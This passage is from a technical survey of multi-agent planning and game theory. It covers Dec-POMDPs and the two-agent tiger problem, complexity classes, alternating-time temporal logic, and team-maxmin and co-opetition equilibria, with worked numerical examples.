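
Value iteration still works, but it must solve a linear program for every state. The best policy may need to randomise, which is never necessary in an MDP. Littman illustrates this with soccer on a 20-square grid, where a defender can block any fixed sequence of moves by standing where the attacker wants to go.

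Littman used this game to compare two learning methods. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience and looks for a deterministic policy. Minimax-Q replaces the maximum in Q-learning's update with a maximin, so it can learn to randomise. Littman trained two players with each method for a million steps, one against random moves and the other against a copy of itself. All four players won more than 99% of their games against a random opponent. Against a simple hand-written strategy, one Q-learning player won 76% of its games and the other 26%, while the minimax-Q players each won about half.

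Littman then froze each player and trained a new opponent to beat it. The Q-learning players could not score. The minimax-Q players won 35% and 37.5% of their games, less than the 50% that an optimal policy should guarantee, because they had not finished learning. Good results against a few opponents therefore did not reliably predict how a player would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

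In 1996, Craig Boutilier studied the opposite case, the multi-agent MDP, in which all agents receive the same payoff. If one planner controls all the agents, this is an ordinary MDP whose actions are joint actions. If each agent computes its own policy, they can fail to coordinate despite their shared goal. Suppose two robots reach a fork and earn 10 if they take the same tunnel, but lose 10 if they split up. It is optimal for both to go left or both to go right, so a robot that knows the optimal policies still doesn't know which tunnel to take. If each picks at random, they earn 0 on average.

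This is Boutilier's *coordination problem*. The robots can solve it with a convention, such as numbering themselves and their actions in advance and always choosing the first optimal joint action in that order. Boutilier also studied agents that learn a convention by facing the same choice repeatedly. The robots can also use a signal, such as one robot announcing its choice or a light that both can see.

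Having a convention can also affect the robots' earlier decisions. If they could earn 5 from another job instead of going to the fork, they should take that job unless they know how they will coordinate.

### The two-agent tiger problem

A convention for choosing among optimal joint actions works only if the agents can identify the same ones. In a Dec-POMDP they may not be able to, because each agent has its own observations. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, Nair, Tambe and colleagues (2003) assume that a central planner computes all the policies beforehand. The planner can settle any ties, so the coordination problem disappears. During execution, the agents know one another's policies but not one another's observations.

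Nair and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two agents facing two doors. A tiger is behind one door and riches are behind the other. At each step, an agent can listen or open either door. If both listen, each independently hears a growl from the correct side with probability 0.85. Opening any door puts the tiger behind a random door again. The team earns:

- 20 if both open the door to the riches, and −50 if both open the tiger's door
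- −100 if they open different doors
- 9 if only one opens a door and finds the riches, and −101 if it finds the tiger
- −2 if both listen.

With three steps and no messages, the best joint plan is for both to listen twice. Each then opens the door opposite the growls if its own two growls agree, and otherwise listens again. An agent hears two correct growls with probability 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. Multiplying these probabilities for the two agents gives the expected reward of the last step:

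$$0.5220(20)+0.0005(-50)+0.0325(-100)+0.3685(9)+0.0115(-101)+0.0650(-2)\approx 9.19.$$

Listening twice costs 4, so the plan is worth 5.19. In about 41% of cases the agents take different actions at the last step.

If they can share their observations, they have four growls to go on and can always act together. They should listen twice and then open the door that most of the growls favour, or listen again if the growls are tied. They open the right door with probability 0.8905 and the wrong one with probability 0.0120, so the plan is worth

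$$0.8905(20)+0.0120(-50)+0.0975(-2)-4\approx 13.02.$$

The robots need to exchange messages only once, just before the last step, so the exchange is worthwhile if it costs less than 7.8 in total.

Sharing what they hear still helps the agents when the messages arrive one step late. At the last step, both agents know the first pair of growls, but each knows only its own second growl. They do best to ignore the second growls, because acting on them would risk opening different doors. If the first two growls agree, both agents open the opposite door, and otherwise they listen.

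| Communication | Best value, two steps | Best value, three steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 5.19 |
| One step late | −4 | 8.82 |
| Immediate | 10.82 | 13.02 |

With only two steps and no immediate communication, the agents should never open a door. After hearing one growl each, they would disagree about the tiger's location in 25.5% of cases, and the penalty of 100 for opening different doors makes acting on what they heard too risky.

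These figures measure the value of communication during play, because the agents already have the best plan they could agree on beforehand. *Coordinating Highly Contingent Plans* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which agreeing beforehand matters much more. Agent A can do a job worth 100, or a preparatory job that succeeds 80% of the time and is worth only 1. Agent B can also earn 100 on its own, but if A's preparation succeeds, B can try a job with an 80% chance of earning 10,000.

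Agents that plan separately each take the safe job worth 100, for a total of 200. If A commits to the preparation and B relies on it, they expect to earn 6,400.8 together. If A can also report whether the preparation worked, B can fall back on its safe job when it fails, which raises the expected total to 6,420.8. Almost all the gain comes from the commitment, because each agent mainly needs to know what the other intends to do, which they can settle in advance. In the tiger problem, each agent needs to know what the other has heard, which it can learn only during execution.

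### Why private observations make planning harder

An agent planning alone can summarise the growls it has heard as a *belief*, a probability for each state, instead of remembering every one, and choose its next action from that. If it has heard two growls from the left and one from the right, its belief is the same as after a single growl from the left.

An agent in a team also has to predict its partner's actions, which depend on the partner's observations and policy. The planner therefore has to choose an action for every sequence of observations. Over three steps in the tiger problem, each agent has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible observation sequences and three possible actions after each, which allows 3⁷ = 2,187 policies per agent and about 4.8 million joint policies. A fourth step raises the number of joint policies to about 206 trillion.

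To compare the difficulty of different planning problems, computer scientists sort them into classes:

- **P**: a computer can solve the problem in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of its size.
- **NP**: a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, but finding one may take much longer.
- **PSPACE**: the class of Tennenholtz and Moses's planning problem, which limits memory, rather than time, to a fixed power of the problem's size.
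- **NEXP**: checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, and the solution itself may be exponentially long.
- **NEXP with an NP oracle**: as for NEXP, but the computer that checks the solution can also get instant answers to questions in NP.

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. NEXP-complete problems are provably outside P, which nobody has proved for NP-complete or PSPACE-complete ones.

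Tennenholtz and Moses had found that adding agents did not move their planning problem into a harder complexity class, but Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that it can when the agents don't share their observations. Deciding whether a single agent can reach a given expected reward in a POMDP within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents that share a reward but not their observations.

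*Competition adds complexity* (Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2007) gives a simplified version of the proof. It starts from a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, in which a huge square board must be covered with tiles so that all neighbouring tiles match. If each row and column has $2^k$ squares, naming a position takes only $2k$ bits, but a complete solution has to list $2^{2k}$ tiles.

The proof turns this puzzle into a planning problem for two agents. Each agent observes a position, one bit at a time, and has to name the tile that belongs there. If both get the same position, their tiles must be identical, and if they get neighbouring positions, their tiles must match along the shared edge. Neither agent knows which test it faces. A wrong answer carries a penalty that makes the expected reward negative even if every other answer is right, so the agents can succeed only if both follow the same correct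 solution for the whole board. Finding successful policies therefore means solving the puzzle. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they could choose two tiles that fit without knowing how to fill the rest of the board.

### What communication and competition change

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to this model. In each step, agents observe, send messages and then act, and each message may reduce the team's reward. If messages don't reduce the reward and are instant and reliable, sharing every observation is at least as good as any other message policy, because an agent with all the information can work out what it would have known under another policy and act accordingly. The team then has one common history and can plan as a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions, which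 brings the problem back from NEXP to PSPACE.

If messages have a cost, the planner also has to decide when to send them, and the problem remains NEXP-complete in general. Pynadath and Tambe used their model to test rules for sending messages based on joint intentions. Jennings's approach did well under many conditions but could be outperformed under others. STEAM tended to send unnecessary messages in a substantial range of problems. Pynadath and Tambe also derived a rule that came closer to the best possible result but required more computation.

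Goldsmith and Mundhenk asked whether one of two opposing teams has policies that give all its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. This problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle when each team has at least two agents. A computer could check a proposed set of policies by using the oracle to determine whether the other team has a reply that defeats it. In the corresponding puzzle, the first team must tile its board so that the other team cannot complete a second board starting from the last row of the first. In *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Allen later proved that a contest between two teams of any size is complete for the same class under one definition of rational competition.

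In Goldsmith and Mundhenk's version, the first team must commit to deterministic policies that work against every possible reply, as if robot A had to choose a corridor before the hostile robot B decided which one to block. The result therefore does not show how hard it is to find the best randomised plan.

The table combines these results for planning over a limited number of steps:

| Problem | No messages, or messages at a cost | Free messages |
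|---|---|---|
| Team, each agent sees the state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Team, combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
| Team, combined observations leave the state uncertain | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Team, no observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Two competing teams, private observations | complete for NEXP with an NP oracle (no messages) | – |

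Communication makes no difference in the first and fourth rows, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. The fourth row also shows that making planning easier does not necessarily help the agents, since switching off every sensor would reduce the complexity from NEXP to NP but would usually lower their reward.

Limiting the agents' memory has a similar effect. Goldsmith and Mundhenk show that finding good policies for a cooperative team is NP-complete if each agent can respond only to its latest observation, because these policies are short enough to write down and check quickly. In the tiger problem, such agents could not compare two successive growls.

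### Unreliable messages

Real networks fall between unrestricted communication and none. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis (2008), in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, consider robots on a wireless link that usually delivers messages on time. They first show that a fixed delay of one step is much easier to plan for than no communication, because at each step the agents share a belief based on everything up to the previous step, and each has only one private observation beyond that. The planner can therefore calculate values from the shared belief, much as in a single-agent POMDP.

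If a message arrives on time with probability $p$, the planner can weight the two cases:

$$Q=R+p\,F_0+(1-p)\,F_1,$$

where $F_0$ and $F_1$ are the expected future rewards when the next messages arrive on time and one step late. For example, if $p$ is one half in the three-step tiger problem, the expected value is halfway between 8.82 and 13.02, or about 10.9. The method is exact only if messages are never more than one step late, and the work of planning for longer delays grows doubly exponentially with their length.

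### Hard in the worst case

Complexity classes describe how the hardest instances of a problem scale, so they do not predict how long a particular warehouse or rescue problem will take to solve. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, shows how much standard test problems differ. Two joint policies for the steps so far are equivalent for future planning if they lead to the same probabilities for the current state and the agents' past observations. In the tiger problem, the 4.78 million joint policies for the first three steps reduce to 4,520 distinct cases. In a hotel problem, 59,000 joint policies for the first two steps reduce to four. A firefighting problem has 729 joint policies for the first two steps, and no two are equivalent.

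Planners also save work by calculating the reward the agents could get with better information. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2008) proves that several such estimates are never lower than the true value. A planner can therefore discard a partial plan if its estimate is lower than the value of a complete plan already found.

The choice of estimate can greatly change how many partial plans a search creates. In Oliehoek's 2013 experiments, a search that assumed the agents would soon be able to see the state created more than 43,000 partial plans to solve a five-step tiger problem. A search that assumed they would share observations one step late created only about 200 for a six-step problem. Detecting equivalent plans also let the program solve a five-step hotel problem that had previously exceeded its memory limit.

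In many practical problems, the agents also affect one another only occasionally. Spaan and Melo (2008), in *Interaction-Driven Markov Games for Decentralized Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty*, describe two robots crossing a small building to reach different goals. They can ignore each other except near a doorway, where they might collide. Spaan and Melo give each robot its own MDP and add a common-payoff Markov game for the area around the doorway, which is the only place the robots communicate. This avoids most of the work of solving a Dec-POMDP, but it works only if each robot knows its own position and the channel near the doorway is reliable.

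Even a problem in P can be too large to solve in practice. The time needed may grow only moderately with the number of states, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Each robot in Spaan and Melo's building has 21 possible positions, so ten robots would have about 17 trillion joint states.

### Planning against a model of the other agent

A Dec-POMDP needs a shared reward and a planner that can give every agent its policy, but agents with different owners may have neither. Nash equilibrium is the usual solution concept in that case, but Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, raise two objections to using it to control an agent. There may be several equilibria with no clear way to choose between them, and an equilibrium does not specify what an agent should do if it expects the others to deviate.

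Their alternative, the *interactive POMDP*, takes one agent's point of view. It keeps the structure of a single-agent POMDP but enlarges the state. For agent $i$ facing agent $j$, the new set of states is

$$IS_i=S\times M_j,$$

where $M_j$ is the set of possible models of $j$. A simple model might assume that $j$ chooses every action with equal probability. A more elaborate one includes $j$'s rewards, observations and beliefs, and predicts that $j$ will act rationally on them. Agent $i$ assigns a probability to each combination of state and model, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the policy that is best on average.

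For example, in the crate problem where leaving a partner yields 3, carrying is worthwhile only if the partner is more than 75% likely to carry too. A robot whose models give an 80% chance that its partner will carry should therefore carry.

An ordinary POMDP can include the other agent only as background noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the drawback with a version of the tiger problem in which the prize carries a reward of 10, meeting the tiger a penalty of 100 and listening a penalty of 1. With one step left, an agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. If another agent opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step, two growls in a row are weaker evidence, because the tiger may have moved between them. An agent that treats the other's actions as noise can never learn how the other behaves. An interactive POMDP lets it revise its predictions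 of those actions, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that the resulting policies are at least as good and usually better.

The extra modelling takes a lot of computation, because agent $i$'s beliefs may include beliefs about what $j$ believes about $i$, and so on without end. In general, a computer can only approximate the best policy, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the nesting at a fixed depth. The policy also depends on the models the agent starts with. If two robots each wrongly expect the other to work alone, both will leave the crate, although both would have preferred to carry it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left open whether agents that plan this way would reach an equilibrium, and which one.

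## From 1997: coalitions that plan against outsiders

An agent that plans with an interactive POMDP relies on its models of the other agents. A coalition that does not trust such models can look for a plan that works whatever the outsiders do, which is the standard von Neumann and Morgenstern used to value coalitions. Two groups applied this standard to planning in 1997. Computer scientists who check the design of complex systems asked which goals a coalition can force, and game theorists asked what payoff it can guarantee.

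### What a coalition can force

In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman created a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about. They wanted to check systems whose parts must work in an environment the designer does not control. Suppose a processor must always be able to read a memory cell. Earlier logics could state that it reads the cell in at least one possible course of events, but this may be true only because the other processors happen not to block it. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can state that the processor is able to read the cell whatever the others do.

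ATL does this with a coalition operator. The formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle\varphi$ is true in a state if the members of coalition $A$ have strategies that make $\varphi$ true whatever the outsiders do. The condition $\varphi$ can be about the next state ($\bigcirc$), some later state ($\Diamond$) or all states from now on ($\Box$), or it can require one fact to hold until another does.

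The model behind such a formula is a *concurrent game structure*. It lists the states, the moves open to each agent in each state, and the next state that follows from every combination of moves. One of Alur and colleagues' examples is a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. Only one of them has a choice in each state:

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
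| Outside | train | outside, requesting |
| Requesting | controller | permitted, outside, requesting |
| Permitted | train | inside, outside |
| Inside | controller | inside, outside |

To find out where a coalition can force a goal, a program works backwards from the states in which the goal already holds. Let $\mathrm{Pre}(A,X)$ be the set of states from which $A$ can make sure that the next state lies in $X$. The program starts with the goal states $X_0$ and computes

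$$X_{k+1}=X_k\cup\mathrm{Pre}(A,X_k)$$

until the set stops growing. The final set is a *fixed point*, because another round would leave it unchanged.

Suppose the goal is for the train to get inside. If the train and the controller work together, the program starts with "inside" and adds "permitted", because the train can enter. It then adds "requesting", because the controller can grant permission, and finally "outside", so together they can reach the goal from every state. For the train alone, the program adds "permitted" and stops, because the controller can refuse a request. The controller alone cannot force the train to enter, but it can keep out a train that does not yet have permission by refusing every request.

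The same computation produces a plan if the program also records which moves allowed it to add each state. Jamroga made this change in *Strategic Planning through Model Checking of ATL Formulae* and illustrated it with a rocket that must take cargo from London to Paris. Agent x can load, unload or fly the rocket, y can unload or fly it, and z can load or refuel it. If some agents load while others unload, the larger group prevails, and a tie leaves the cargo where it is. Flying takes priority over loading and unloading, and each flight uses up the fuel.

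Alone, x cannot guarantee delivery even when the loaded rocket is already in Paris, because z can cancel out its unloading. Together, x and y can deliver cargo from London if the rocket is there with fuel in it, but they cannot refuel it. The coalition of x and z can deliver the cargo from any state, even if y does its best to stop them. If the cargo and an empty rocket are both in London, their plan is as follows:

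1. Both load the cargo, which outvotes y if it tries to unload.
2. z refuels the rocket while x keeps loading, so that y can achieve no more than a tie.
3. x flies the rocket to Paris.
4. x unloads the cargo. The tank is empty, so y cannot fly the rocket away.

Instead of giving each coalition a number, as a characteristic function does, ATL gives it a set of states from which it can reach its goal. Jamroga's version adds instructions for getting there. ATL accepts only plans that never fail, which rules out many useful ones. In the corridor problem, robot A chooses one of two corridors and hostile robot B blocks one. A cannot guarantee that it gets through and B cannot guarantee that A fails, so ATL finds no winning plan for either. A can still secure an average of 3/4 by randomising, but ATL does not capture this.

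The modeller can also assume that outsiders are not fully hostile. Alur and colleagues show that the train can get inside on its own if the controller must eventually grant permission to a train that keeps asking. Assuming only that the controller eventually answers every request is not enough, because it can refuse each one.

Evaluating an ATL formula takes time proportional to the length of the formula and the size of the structure, although the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of variables in the system's description. This holds when every agent sees the current state. If agents have private observations, the problem is undecidable in general, so no program can answer every case correctly.

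### Strategies that agents can abandon

ATL lets an agent choose a new strategy each time a formula refers to its abilities. In 2007, Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, showed that this can give surprising answers. In their example, an agent can wait or take control of a shared resource. Once it has taken control, it has the resource for one step and then loses access for good. Let $p$ mean that agent $a$ controls the resource. The formula

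$$\langle\langle a\rangle\rangle\Box\,\langle\langle a\rangle\rangle\bigcirc p$$

states that $a$ can ensure that it is always able to take control in the next step. In ATL this is true. The agent's strategy is to wait forever, and at every moment it could drop that strategy and take the resource. It can thus keep its access only by never using it.

Ågotnes and colleagues define an alternative in which strategies are irrevocable. When an agent chooses a strategy, they delete its other moves from the model before evaluating the rest of the formula. An agent that has committed to waiting forever can no longer take the resource, so the formula is false. They compare the strategies of ordinary ATL to intentions that an agent may abandon, and irrevocable strategies to commitments that it no longer controls. Ordinary ATL suits a robot that can replan at any time, while the irrevocable version suits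 one that will run a fixed control program, because its designer needs to know what that program rules out.

Irrevocable strategies also make memory important. Suppose the agent wants to wait for one step and then take the resource. The state is the same before and after waiting, so a strategy based only on the current state must either take the resource immediately or wait forever. A strategy that also uses the agent's history can wait once and then take it. In ordinary ATL, by contrast, allowing strategies to use memory never changes which formulas are true.

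Irrevocability also makes evaluating a formula NP-hard. Mogavero, Murano and Vardi later developed a variant in which planning agents remember the past and can "relent", changing their goals and strategies because of it (*Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*).

### Teammates who cannot share a coin

A coalition that cannot force an outcome may still be able to guarantee a good average payoff by randomising. Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied this in 1997 for a *team*, a coalition whose members all have the same payoff, facing a single adversary in a zero-sum game. In their *team-maxmin equilibrium*, the members can settle on their probabilities in advance, but each makes its own random choice. If there are $n$ players, including the adversary, the team's value is

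$$v_{\text{No}}=\max_{\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{n-1}}\;\min_{\pi_n}\;u_T(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{n-1},\pi_n),$$

where $u_T$ is the team's payoff and "No" stands for no communication.

For example, suppose an intruder is about to leave a warehouse by the north or south exit, and two guard robots can stop it only if both are at the exit it uses. The guards get 1 if they stop it and 0 if they don't. If they independently go north with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they stop the intruder with probability $pq$ when it goes north and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when it goes south. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. The guards reach 1/4 if each chooses an exit by tossing a fair coin.

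If both guards can follow the same coin toss, they always go to the same exit and stop the intruder half the time. They cannot guarantee more, because the intruder can choose an exit by tossing its own coin. This is a correlated plan, as in Aumann's game of chicken, but here each guard is willing to follow its instructions because the guards share a payoff.

The team-maxmin equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium for the team and is unique apart from ties. Other equilibria may be much worse. If there is also an exit to the east, one equilibrium has one guard watching the north exit, the other watching the south exit and the intruder leaving by the east. Neither guard can stop the intruder by moving alone. If each guard instead chose among the three exits with equal probability, they would catch the intruder one time in nine. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017)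 proves that the worst Nash equilibrium can be infinitely worse than the best one, even with two teammates and two actions each.

Basilico and colleagues also calculate how much a team can lose by not correlating its actions. Their *price of uncorrelation* is the value with correlation divided by the value without it, after rescaling the team's payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. If each player has $m$ actions,

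$$\frac{v_{\text{Cor}}}{v_{\text{No}}}\le m^{\,n-2}.$$

The two guards and the intruder reach this limit, since ½ divided by ¼ is 2 and $2^{3-2}=2$. The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. If there were ten exits and five guards all had to choose the same one as the intruder, they would succeed one time in 10 with a shared signal and one time in 100,000 without it.

To prove the limit, Basilico and colleagues turn a correlated plan into an independent one. One member plays each of its actions with the same overall probability as before. Each of the other $n-2$ members chooses with equal probability among the actions it sometimes takes in the correlated plan. Every combination of actions then has at least $1/m^{\,n-2}$ of its original probability, so the team keeps at least that fraction of its payoff. This conversion is also a quick way to build an independent plan, although the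 guarantee is weak for large teams.

### Talking before and during play

When everyone acts once and at the same time, communication can only give teammates a shared source of randomness. When a game unfolds over several steps, teammates can also tell each other what they have seen. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) therefore compares three cases. With no communication, the team uses its team-maxmin equilibrium. With communication only before play, a *correlation device* draws a complete joint plan at random and gives each member its part, and the members then act without further contact. With communication before and during play, a *communication device* collects what the members observe and recommends their actions as the game goes on.

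Celli and Gatti point out that different security agencies may protect the same site without being able to share information, and that units operating in secret may have to stay silent. Since members can ignore any communication that does not help them, the values of the three cases follow the order

$$v_{\text{Com}}\ge v_{\text{Cor}}\ge v_{\text{No}}.$$

One of Celli and Gatti's examples adds a "spy", a teammate that sees the adversary's move but has no other part in the game. In the warehouse, this could be a camera robot that sees which exit the intruder has chosen. If it can tell the guards, they always stop the intruder. If the robots can communicate only beforehand, the camera is useless and the guards have to rely on a shared coin. The table also shows how hard it is to find the team's best plan in a game with several steps:

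| Communication | Chance of stopping the intruder | Finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | NP-hard |
| Before play | 1/2 | NP-hard |
| Before and during play | 1 | polynomial time |

An agreement made beforehand can also hide the meaning of messages that the adversary will overhear. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one player sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and publicly announces a bit of its choice. Its teammate and an opponent then each guess the original bit, and the team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

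Without a shared secret, the opponent learns everything from the announcement that the teammate does, so the team can win at most a quarter of the time. If the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand, they can agree that the announcement will be true after heads and false after tails. The teammate can then always work out the bit, while the opponent can only guess, so the team wins half the time.

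The value of communication during play can be much larger. Suppose the team has a spy and one guard, and there are $m$ exits. The guard always succeeds if the spy can report what it sees, and succeeds with probability $1/m$ otherwise, so the loss ratio is $m$. This game has $m^2$ possible endings, so the ratio is the square root of the number of endings. A three-player game with 2,048 endings could therefore have a loss ratio of more than 45.

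Celli and Gatti looked for such losses in randomly generated games, with two options at each decision and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In three-player games with 2,048 endings, communicating before and during play was on average less than twice as valuable as communicating only before play. The ratio tended to be higher when players had less information about the state of the game.

This result is encouraging for teams that must stay silent, but random payoffs seldom produce a game like the one with the exits, where only one combination of actions earns anything. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about security problems where teammates have to match an adversary's move exactly.

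### Why silence makes planning harder

With full communication, the team can plan as a single player, as it can in a Dec-POMDP with free messages. The game then becomes a two-player zero-sum game, which a linear program can solve in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

When teammates can talk only beforehand, the correlation device must choose among complete joint plans. Like the joint policies of a Dec-POMDP, these plans cover everything each member might observe, and their number grows exponentially.

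Finding the best correlated plan is NP-hard even for a team of two. The problem is still hard when the team knows the adversary's plan, because the adversary then becomes a source of chance events and the teammates face much the same problem as in a Dec-POMDP. The complexity class is lower than NEXP because Celli and Gatti measure problem size by the complete game tree, which may be exponentially larger than a Dec-POMDP's compact description.

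The solution itself can be short. Celli and Gatti prove that some optimal correlated plan uses no more joint plans than the adversary has sequences of moves. The difficulty lies in finding the right ones. Their algorithm uses *column generation*, a standard technique for linear programs with too many variables to list, and builds up a collection of useful joint plans:

1. Assume that the adversary chooses all its moves with equal probability, and find the team's best joint plan against it.
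2. Add this joint plan to the collection.
3. Solve the game as if the team could use only the plans in the collection. This gives the team's best mixture of them and the adversary's best reply.
4. Find the team's best joint plan against the adversary's new strategy. If it is already in the collection, stop. Otherwise, return to step 2.

In the warehouse without a camera, the algorithm might start with "both go north". The intruder's best reply is to go south, so the algorithm adds "both go south". The team now does best by using each plan half the time, and the intruder does best by tossing a coin to choose an exit. Sending the guards to different exits never helps, so the algorithm stops after considering two of the four joint plans.

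Finding each new joint plan is still an NP-hard problem, which the algorithm solves with an integer program. Even so, the algorithm solved games with more than 2,000 endings within an hour. The linear program for full communication solved games with more than 16,000 endings. Calculations for teams without communication took far longer as games grew, and their running times varied widely.

Carminati and colleagues instead convert the whole problem into a two-player game that existing methods can solve. They first replace each team with a coordinator that makes every member's decisions. This coordinator has to forget one member's private information when it acts for another, and standard methods for two-player games do not work with players that forget. They therefore build an equivalent *belief game*, in which the coordinator tracks the situations its members might be in and chooses an instruction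 for each situation.

The belief game can be exponentially larger than the original, so they also developed a more compact version that merges repeated parts. Its size is at most roughly

$$|H|\,(b+1)^{k+1},$$

where $|H|$ is the number of positions in the original game, $b$ is the largest number of options at any decision and $k$ measures how much teammates' information differs. With two options, the original size grows by a factor of about 9 if $k=1$, but by about 177,000 if $k=10$. In their experiments, the method was much faster than its rivals when $k$ was low.

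### When the outsiders are a team too

In games where everyone moves once and the payoffs fit in a table, a team that can correlate its actions behaves as one player, and linear programming finds its best plan in time polynomial in the size of the table. If the members must randomise independently, finding the team's best plan is NP-hard. Researchers have therefore asked whether they can at least find some Nash equilibrium quickly, even a poor one.

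Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, completed the answer in June 2026:

| Players on each side | Finding a Nash equilibrium | Error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| One against one | polynomial time | none |
| Two or more against one | CLS-complete | exponentially small |
| Two or more against two or more | PPAD-complete | polynomially small |

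*PPAD* contains problems that always have a solution, for reasons similar to those behind Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game is PPAD-complete. *CLS* is the part of PPAD in which a series of small improvements will also reach a solution, though it may take a very long time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in either class.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem makes two-player zero-sum games easy to solve. Anagnostides and colleagues show that this advantage disappears in games between two teams with exactly opposite interests, even if each team has only two members, when those members randomise independently. Finding an equilibrium is then as hard as in a game with any mixture of interests. They suggest that this explains why some natural learning algorithms fail to converge even in two-against-two games.

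The two-team result is also stronger in one respect than the single-adversary result, because it applies even to approximate equilibria, where a player could still gain a little by deviating, provided the permitted gain shrinks polynomially as the game grows. It remains open whether finding an equilibrium becomes easier if the permitted gain stays fixed.

### Teams whose members want different things

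All these results assume that teammates have identical payoffs, so none of them has a reason to disobey a plan that is good for the team. Zhang (2026) drops this assumption in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*. The paper's examples are countries that cooperate on climate or biodiversity but want different things from the agreement.

Zhang uses the game of chicken from the narrow corridor to show what can go wrong. The robots get 6 each if both yield and nothing if both push on. If only one pushes on, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. The two robots are now a team facing an adversary with two actions. One of these is always worse for the adversary, so it always takes the other, and the robots' payoffs are the same as before.

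Suppose a planner treats the robots as a true team and gives each the average payoff in every cell. Each robot then appears to get 6 if both yield, 4.5 if one pushes on and 0 if both push on. The planner tells both to yield, expecting a total of 12. But each robot actually gets 7 by pushing on while the other yields, and if both push on, they get nothing.

A *co-opetition equilibrium* accounts for such temptations. The team's members follow a correlated equilibrium among themselves, while the adversary receives no instructions and plays its best reply to the team's probabilities. Given that reply, no member can gain by disobeying alone, though two members of a larger team might still gain by disobeying together.

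In the corridor, the best such plan tells both robots to yield half the time and tells one of them to push on the rest of the time, each equally often. A robot that hears "yield" knows that its partner will yield with probability 2/3, so it expects 14/3 whether it obeys or pushes on. The robots earn 10.5 in total, compared with 10 under the traffic controller's plan described earlier and about 9.3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. (Zhang describes the loss from ignoring their differences as infinite in this game, but the paper's own definition gives 10.5. The loss does grow without limit in a series of games with ever larger payoffs.)

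A co-opetition equilibrium always exists, because every Nash equilibrium is one. Finding one is PPAD-complete, even for a team of two against one adversary, and finding the best one for the team is NP-hard. To prove PPAD-hardness, Zhang takes any two-player game, makes one player the adversary and gives the other a teammate with only one possible action. The teammate's payoff offsets the other two, so the game becomes zero-sum, but the original players still face the same choices. Any method for finding co-opetition equilibria would therefore also find Nash equilibria in two-player games.

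The problem becomes easy again if each member's gain or loss from disobeying is proportional to the team's. For example, one member might receive 70% of the team's income and the other 30%. Both then want to maximize the total, and a linear program finds the best plan. The robots in the corridor could meet this condition by making a binding agreement to split their income equally. The planner's averaged payoffs would then be their actual payoffs, neither robot would gain by pushing on, and they could earn the full 12 without a mediator.

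## From 2002: classical planning for agents with their own goals

The methods for team games start from a payoff for every way a game can end. A classical planning problem usually gives only a list of actions and the facts each agent wants to be true at the end. To look for an equilibrium in such a problem, a planner first needs a way to rank joint plans by how reliably they achieve a goal. Bowling and colleagues proposed one in 2002, in the paper that introduced the four-square soccer field.

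### Four strengths of plan

In their model, actions can have several possible results, but these have no probabilities attached. Each agent has a table that lists one or more permitted actions for every state, and it may take any of them. The agents' tables together determine which sequences of states can occur. Bowling and colleagues grade the joint plan separately for each agent:

1. It is *weak* if at least one possible sequence reaches the agent's goal.
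2. It is *strong cyclic* if the goal always remains within reach, although the agents may go round in circles forever.
3. It is *strong* if every possible sequence reaches the goal.
4. It is *perfect* if every possible sequence reaches the goal and eventually stays there.

A joint plan is a *planning equilibrium* if no agent can raise its own grade by changing its table while the others keep theirs.

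On the soccer field, A's plan of waiting for a player who moves at random to move away is strong cyclic. If B is a teammate, or wants A to score through the southern square, A's plan is perfect. If B is an opponent, A's plan is only weak, but no other plan would be better than weak.

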